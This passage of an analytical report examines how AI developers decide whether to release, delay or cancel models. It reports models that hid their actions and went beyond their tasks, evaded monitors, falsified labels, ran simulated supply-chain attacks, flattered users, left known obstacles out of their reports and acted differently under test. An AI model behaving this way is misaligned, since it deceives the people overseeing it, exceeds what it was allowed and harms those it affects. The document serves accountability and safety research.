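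Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so methods already in use could have closed much of the shortfall.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company matching the best practices would have scored 75 per cent but the median company scored 20. Most companies scored zero on whether they had an executive dedicated to managing risk, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

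Every company also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Unless a company sets that limit, nobody can use its record to check whether a model stayed within it, even if the record covers the company's tests, safeguards and reasoning in full. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold the companies to account.

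The scores measure how close each company came to a demanding ideal. The criteria follow a risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also worked on the assessment. The framework draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The study assessed written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI has added a second framework, so the ranking may have changed.

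Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The California law now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days, and New York's will do the same. But OpenAI could argue that this duty covers its *Frontier Governance Framework* and not its *Preparedness Framework*.

### A model decision record

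A useful record can be short. In the example below, an invented company wants to release a model called K but is unsure whether K can carry out cyberattacks without human help. The last column shows roughly how much of each item developers usually publish in system cards.

| Item | Entry in the record | In published system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can we release K to the public on our own servers on 1 March? | Usually implied |
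| Threshold, fixed on 5 January | K counts as below the capability threshold only if the top of the 95 per cent interval for its success rate in simulated attacks is under 15 per cent. The safeguards pass only if the top of the interval for the share of harmful requests they miss is under 2 per cent. | Capability threshold usually; pass marks sometimes; date they were set rarely |
| Results | K succeeded in 6 of 60 independent attacks, or 10 per cent (interval 4 to 21). The safeguards missed 2 of 400 independent harmful requests, or 0.5 per cent (interval 0.1 to 1.8). | Scores usually; uncertainty sometimes |
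| Evidence of danger | The previous model succeeded in 3 per cent of attacks. We stopped each run after four hours, and longer runs might succeed more often. | Often |
| Evidence of safety | All six successes were against networks that nobody was defending. An outside team found no universal jailbreak in 200 hours, although it had broken a deliberately weakened version of the safeguards in 10. | Often, but rarely with a check on the testers like this one |
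| Dissent | Two of seven advisers wanted to wait four weeks for longer runs. The other five thought the safeguards were adequate even if K had crossed the threshold. | Rarely |
| Decision and owner | Treat K as having crossed the threshold and release it with safeguards. Decided by the chief executive on 20 February. | Decision usually; individual responsibility less often |
| Conditions | Keep the weights private. Allow only vetted users to do advanced security work. Finish the longer runs by 15 April. | Safeguards usually; deadlines rarely |
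| Finding that would reverse the decision | Suspend public access within 24 hours if the outside team confirms a universal jailbreak, or if K succeeds in more than 30 per cent of the longer runs. The board's safety committee decides whether either has happened. | Rarely |

K's measured success rate was below 15 per cent, so a hurried executive could have called the result a pass. The rule set in January prevented this because the interval extended to 21 per cent. The rule also let the two advisers object only that a four-hour limit might have hidden some of K's ability, without having to argue that K was dangerous in general. The company can check by 15 April whether they were right.

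The record also shows which findings could undermine the decision. The five advisers in the majority relied on the safeguards, so a successful jailbreak would remove their main reason for supporting the release. If K succeeded much more often in the longer runs, safeguards that were adequate for its apparent ability might not be enough.

A company might object that advisers will be less frank if they expect the public to read their disagreements, or that lawyers will use the record against it. It could address the first concern by publishing the substance of each objection without names and giving the full version to the board. The legal risk is harder to avoid, but a company that can show it set its threshold beforehand and followed it is in a better position than one that has to reconstruct its reasons after an accident. SB 53 gives some protection to staff who assess catastrophic risks.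 It requires large developers to let them report serious dangers or breaches of the law anonymously, and to share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. That channel is for alleged danger or wrongdoing, so an adviser who simply wants four more weeks of testing needs to be able to put the objection in the ordinary record.

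## Launches that were delayed, changed or cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Developers rarely cancel a model publicly so close to launch. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour more than its abilities. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and the other of how it reported its actions. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that broke the story, summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model tried to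 hide what it had or hadn't done during tasks, and it used outside tools and services to go beyond its assignment without asking permission. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it did not check back for further directions.

The new model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at completing tasks without human help. That improvement would have made both faults more serious, because someone who leaves a model to work alone relies heavily on its final report. The user can often undo the damage if the model reports that it overstepped, but may not know there is any damage if the model hides what it did.

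OpenAI researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. It is not publicly clear who made the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it would fall to the chief executive or a delegate, but the board's Safety and Security Committee could also have halted the release. The case shows that OpenAI's ordinary process can block a release if executives made the decision themselves, but if the committee had to insist, it is evidence of the committee's power instead.

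Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described how the cancellation hurt OpenAI, anticipating suspicion that the safety announcement was publicity. The company lost a major launch a day before its developer conference, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and investors already seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought it negligent to rely on any private company to make such choices, since less cautious competitors have strong incentives to release their models anyway.

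The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" leaves several questions open:

- What did the model score, and what score would have been good enough?
- Did OpenAI set that level before it saw the results?
- Was the bar a fixed level, or the performance of the previous model?
- Could extra safeguards have made up for the faults?
- Could staff continue to use the model inside the company?

The third question matters most for later decisions. Both reported failures were in tests that compared the model with GPT-6 Astra. Requiring each model to behave at least as well as the last one prevents a gradual decline, but offers little protection if the earlier model was not safe enough.

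### What OpenAI knew about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although it had classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the two models on some of OpenAI's tests and on tests by two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Lower figures are better.

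| Test | Evaluator | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a monitor that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to work around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work, with the default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
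| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Carried out a full attack on outside software projects in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI also found that Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra in coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. These tests don't measure how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use, because OpenAI made many of them deliberately difficult and ran some without the usual safeguards. On 9 September, the company revised the card to stress that observing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings.

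AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which the institute asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not affect any real system. AISI switched off the cybersecurity classifiers because they might have blocked the behaviour it wanted to measure.

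In a typical attack, Astra chose a software project outside the exercise, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities to submit the code. It sometimes sent harmless contributions first to gain the developers' trust. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 when AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope. With that instruction, the true rate in those scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

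The system card gives lower figures from AISI's testing: 60 of 499 runs with vague instructions and 2 of 500 with explicit ones. The two accounts may cover different scenarios or use different definitions of an attack, so the gap does not show that the model got worse after release.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written it. This behaviour resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

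AISI cautioned that Astra may have acted as it did because it recognised the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake. But according to the system card, other developers' models in earlier security incidents had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of scope. Robert Kirk of AISI, quoted by Jackson, was still concerned because Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real.

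Apollo had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI published a summary of AISI's findings on launch day, so it knew about the attacks when it released the model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra had improved on its predecessor, while GPT-6.1 Astra got worse in two important areas. The two decisions are therefore consistent if OpenAI gave most weight to its own tests, but harder to reconcile if it gave equal weight to AISI's. However, it is unclear whether OpenAI had seen AISI's comparison with Sol before the launch.

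### How GPT-6.2 Astra came to be released

OpenAI planned to keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults, according to Jackson. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, and further training shapes how it behaves. By reusing it, OpenAI could cancel one version without losing all the work behind it, which probably makes a company more willing to decide against a release.

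The cancellation did not apply to every model numbered 6.1. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models were rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model released outside OpenAI to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

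*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Judging by its name, the "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests both models refuse after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

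OpenAI therefore cannot have required a new model to match the previous one on every measure. The company may reasonably have judged that failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than hiding an unauthorised action, or that the remaining fault was small. To check this, outsiders would need the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests. Even similar scores did not reassure Mowshowitz, because he expects the challenges to grow and tests to become more misleading as models improve.

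OpenAI had also set itself a condition in the GPT-6 Astra card, writing that it would not let its ability to monitor models decline "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that the models were aligned. The card did not specify the limit. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks that monitors that also see the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he doubts this will last. Without a published limit, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the new model came to it.

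Retraining a model after a failed test also makes the next pass less informative. Suppose a version that is still faulty has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If a company tests three such versions independently and releases the first that passes, it has a 49 per cent chance of releasing a faulty one. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the final version in ways they did not use while fixing it. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra by creating some of its alignment tests after training had finished.

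### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice in the same period. Both decisions were about developing models safely inside the company and affected releases only indirectly.

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it tightened network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A second pause, after a research model gained limited internet access, lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October.

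OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during the second pause, but Jain's reasons concerned the model's own test results. Containment and model behaviour are separate problems, so a company can fix its containment and still have a model that deceives its users. Stopping a release would not have prevented either of the incidents that led to the pauses.

### Earlier delays and changes

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June, Sam Altman wrote on X that the model would arrive later than planned because researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he announced another delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take.

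The second delay lasted about three weeks. The main risk that OpenAI could not correct after release was that attackers would retrain the model, so it trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that even these versions did not reach its High thresholds, and it published the weights as gpt-oss on 5 August. However, OpenAI supported its conclusion partly by comparing the model with o3, which it had classed as below High in biology, and AI Lab Watch had questioned that classification.

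OpenAI delayed a new voice mode for ChatGPT in 2024, partly for safety reasons. It had demonstrated the feature in May and planned to give it to a small group of paying users in late June. On 25 June it announced that it needed another month to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and to prepare its computer systems for millions of users. The first users got access on 30 July. By then, OpenAI had limited the model to four preset voices, added a system to block any others, and worked with more than 100 outside testers. It did not disclose whether the safety work or the preparation of its computer systems took longer.

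Microsoft delayed Recall by about ten months. This Windows feature regularly takes pictures of a user's screen so that the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for release on 18 June, but security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, showed that malicious software could easily read the stored information. The company first made the feature optional and promised stronger encryption, then withdrew it from the June launch. General release began in April 2025. The evidence was much clearer than in most decisions about AI models, because anyone with an early copy could demonstrate the flaw.

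Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 after a warning from Apollo Research but announced no delay. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version and advised against deploying it publicly or internally. Anthropic reported in its system card that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests, it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs.

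Anthropic attributed this largely to the early version being too willing to follow instructions from whoever set it up, since many of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. Anthropic trained the model further and concluded from its own tests that it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's advice concerned the early version, which Anthropic did not release, but confidence in the final version rested mainly on Anthropic's own evidence.

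Testers found deception in both Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra before launch, and both companies went on to release another version. Anthropic kept the name Opus 4 for its improved version, while OpenAI abandoned a planned release and launched the next Astra model under a new number. Whether the public sees the earlier version as a cancelled model or an ordinary stage of development depends partly on whether the next version keeps its name and whether anyone has reported a release date.

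### Delays for other reasons

In May 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta had first aimed for April and then June, before moving the date to the autumn or later. Because the model's performance caused the delay, and not safety concerns, the delay isn't evidence of caution, and little can be inferred from it about how Meta would treat a capable model with worrying safety results.

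The table includes Behemoth for comparison and separates the two training pauses from decisions about release.

| Date | Product | Reason and evidence | Decision-maker | Length of delay | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ChatGPT voice mode | Safety and capacity: content refusals and computer systems not ready | OpenAI | About one month | Preset voices, output blocking, more testing | OpenAI's announcements |
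| June 2024 | Microsoft Recall | Security and privacy: researchers could read stored data | Microsoft | About ten months | Optional use, encryption, identity checks | Microsoft's announcements |
| Spring 2025 | Early version of Claude Opus 4 | Safety: Apollo found frequent deception | Anthropic | None announced | Further training before release | Anthropic's system card |
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Performance: too little improvement | Meta | Several months planned | No release in 2025 | *Wall Street Journal* |
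| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Safety: high-risk areas not fully tested | OpenAI; Altman announced it | About three weeks | Tests of versions retrained for dangerous tasks | Altman's post; OpenAI's announcements |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety: more deception and more actions beyond the task | OpenAI; individual not publicly clear | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra released 50 days later | New version, with similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Ray; Kanchwala; Mowshowitz |
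| August 2026 | Training pause | Safety: a model reached outside systems | OpenAI | One large run resumed on 28 August | Stronger isolation and access limits | eWeek; OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Training pause | Safety: a model gained limited internet access | OpenAI | Eleven days | No live internet access in frontier training | OpenAI |

Of the delays made at least partly for safety, only Recall's lasted more than two months, and Microsoft could sell its new computers without that feature. Each month of delay costs a developer much more when its main product depends on the next model. The table contains too few cases, chosen too unevenly, to show whether that cost changes decisions.

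### Delays nobody hears about

Gaps in the public record also make companies hard to compare. The public learns of a delay only if someone has announced or leaked the original date. Suppose two companies each postpone five of ten planned launches for safety reasons. If the first announces all its dates and the second announces only two, the public might see five delays at the first and one at the second, although both were equally cautious.

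Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had caused many delays. Some of those delays could be in the table, but "many" suggests that most are not. Changes made before a launch are even harder for outsiders to see. The public knows about Apollo's advice on Opus 4, for example, because Anthropic chose to publish it.

California law ties transparency reports to model releases, so cancelling a model does not trigger one. OpenAI has likewise promised to publish test results for major releases. The public may therefore learn much less about a model that failed its tests than about one that passed.

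Companies also choose which reasons to give. A company may cite safety because it can sound more responsible than a shortage of computers or a disappointing model. Or it may blame technical problems, because admitting to a safety failure could attract regulators or lawsuits. When a delay has several causes, as with voice mode, the company can emphasise one without lying.

Even a complete list of delays and cancellations could not show how many were necessary. The public never uses a cancelled model, so nobody can observe the harm or benefits it would have brought. A company could provide better evidence by giving an outside evaluator the cancelled model's test results and the release standard it had set beforehand. The evaluator could then confirm that the model failed the standard and check whether its successor passed the same tests.

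## Releases that went ahead despite warnings

When a company releases a model despite a warning, outsiders can see how the model behaves. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, which was the main model in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

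OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention that there had been doubts before the launch. The company disclosed those doubts a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

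OpenAI had mixed evidence before it launched the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who test each new model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly mentioned flattery. No pre-launch test measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

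The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because good results could not show whether the model was too flattering. People often like being flattered, so a flattering model should do well in such a trial. The *New York Times* later reported that trial users were also more likely to come back each day, but flattery could explain that too.

The software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was relying on the automated tests and the user trial over the testers' impression. That impression was not strong evidence on its own, since staff may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. But OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt off and written a test for it. The company expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

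By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process. Outsiders can check only some of them.

| Promise in May 2025 | Later evidence | Kept? |
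|---|---|---|
| Test for flattery before launches | The GPT-5 system card gave a flattery score of 0.052 for the main model and 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better) | Yes |
| Block launches over faults such as deception, even when the only evidence is indirect or subjective | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse in tests of honesty and staying within its task | Partly; no public case rests on impressions alone |
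| Give hands-on testing more weight | OpenAI does not publish how it weighs this evidence | Unknown |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch | No clear public record | Unknown |
| Improve automated tests, user trials and checks against its published principles for model behaviour | In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests | Partly |
| Announce even small updates and explain known limitations | It announced a "warmer" GPT-5 in August 2025, and later disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports | Largely |

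The hardest promise to keep is to stop a launch when staff have doubts but test results look good, as happened before OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025. Users can also press a company to bring back a model with a known problem. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that they missed the older model. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, although its own measurements had shown that GPT-4o was more flattering than GPT-5.

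### Less time for testing

OpenAI had already faced criticism over GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. The *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. A US senator raised the report in a letter to Sam Altman that August, according to Longterm Wiki.

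Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, frequently had to settle arguments between safety and commercial staff. It also reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within months.

Hurried testing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI later published a report rating GPT-4o's overall risk "medium", a level at which its framework at the time allowed release. But once a company has fixed the launch date, it is harder to justify a test that needs more time, even if the result could change the decision.

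In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Former staff also objected that the company often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the released models.

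Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, so the number of days a test took is only a rough guide to how thorough it was. Automation helps less with elicitation, because experts need time to learn what a new model can do. METR, for example, cautioned that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort might have produced higher scores.

Haste can also make the tests themselves less safe. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Citing the *New York Times*, the letter says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could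 ship on time.

In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The result suggests that the employees had asked for something useful, although spotting a known attack in a replay is easier than catching an unknown one.

### The case for speed

AI companies argue that quick releases can make AI safer. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), Altman has long held that the best way to make AI safer is to release it to the public, so that people find flaws early and developers fix them. Frequent small releases may also give people time to adapt, and a delay can keep a useful tool from people who need it, such as security teams repairing their software.

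The GPT-4o update partly supports this argument. Within days, users helped expose a fault that OpenAI had no test for, and the company withdrew the update before the week was over. OpenAI likewise wrote in its second account that real use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone.

But OpenAI could have discovered the model's flattery before releasing it to hundreds of millions of people. Users in the trial had already talked to the model. The company looked at whether they liked it and how they used it, but those measures did not reveal the problem. Reading a sample of their conversations more closely might have revealed it.

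Learning from use works best when harm appears quickly, users report it and the developer can reverse it. It works poorly for misuse, which attackers keep quiet about, and it may also fail people in distress, who can find a flattering model comforting and so not report it. A company that defends a release this way should be able to explain how it would notice the harm it is unsure about.

### A test before the review

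In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later described the test to the *New York Times*. Microsoft said the trial was small and that its joint safety board with OpenAI had not reviewed it beforehand but approved it later.

A small trial lets members of the public use a model that nobody has cleared, even if the company does not consider it a release. Seeking approval afterwards cannot protect those people, and it puts reviewers in a weaker position because they have to stop a trial that is already running.

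Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to prevent a wider launch after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely. OpenAI's directors also learned of the test late. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee told one of them about it after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

### Late and missing system cards

Several developers have released a model well before publishing its system card, or without publishing one at all.

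| Model | Release | System card | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | The card would also cover features not yet released |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None given at launch |

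A developer that publishes a model card late may still have run the tests. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. However, readers could not check either statement for weeks, while people were already using the models. The delay also gives a company time to see how a release goes before it explains why it thought the model was safe.

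The explanations in the table depend on labels the developers chose themselves. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental while offering it to the public. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking an international commitment to be open about its safety testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

California now requires large developers to publish this kind of information by the time they release a frontier model. A developer could still argue that an "experimental" version is exempt, because the law does not count access given mainly for evaluation as a release.

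### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but was treating it as High.

The watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued a High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

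OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that the model lacked this autonomy.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks of independent work.

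OpenAI treated two uncertain results in opposite ways. It could not show that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway. It also could not measure long-range autonomy definitively, but it left out the other safeguards on the basis of indirect tests and expert judgement. Leaving them out may have been reasonable if the evidence against autonomy was strong. But OpenAI published its reading of the rule in the same document that reported the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed the rule or interpreted it to fit a decision it had already made.

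The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. The models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026). The break-in shows how quickly the exception could stop applying, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved different models.

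Johnston and other critics also thought the models had met the Critical threshold, though he conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the break-in qualified. OpenAI did not answer this question directly and said it was carrying out a review.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

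Warnings about borderline evidence often come from a company's own safety staff, who may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of Astra-class models was becoming harder to monitor, Wang had helped lead the safety case programme, and Balesni had worked on alignment tests. All three worked close to release decisions, but none is publicly known to have opposed a particular release.

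OpenAI says an investigation found that three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

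Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may help explain why the company was strict about secrecy.

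The researchers deny wrongdoing. On 8 October, they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answering what they had been told or had heard about each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for this unprecedented investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
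- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter explains that she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says that he consulted board members, senior executives and his managers, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

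They also deny leaking a story to the news site The Information about model designs that are harder to monitor, and say it undermined their work. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

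Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a written rule that their colleagues and managers did not follow closely. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the rules required at the time. The members of Congress asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. OpenAI may have good security or legal reasons not to answer fully in public.

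Whoever is right, other employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may be afraid to contact outside evaluators at all. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rules for such contact, even if it keeps the details of these cases private.

OpenAI went ahead with embedded assessors in November, though with the kind of limits on access that the researchers had feared.

OpenAI and some of the employees it dismissed earlier have also given conflicting accounts of the dismissals. In 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment. In early 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister (Tech Brew, 2026). She had opposed plans for erotic content in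 ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

These cases don't establish that OpenAI punishes objections. Critics can also break rules, and journalists are more likely to report a critic's dismissal than another employee's.

### Lessons from the Challenger launch

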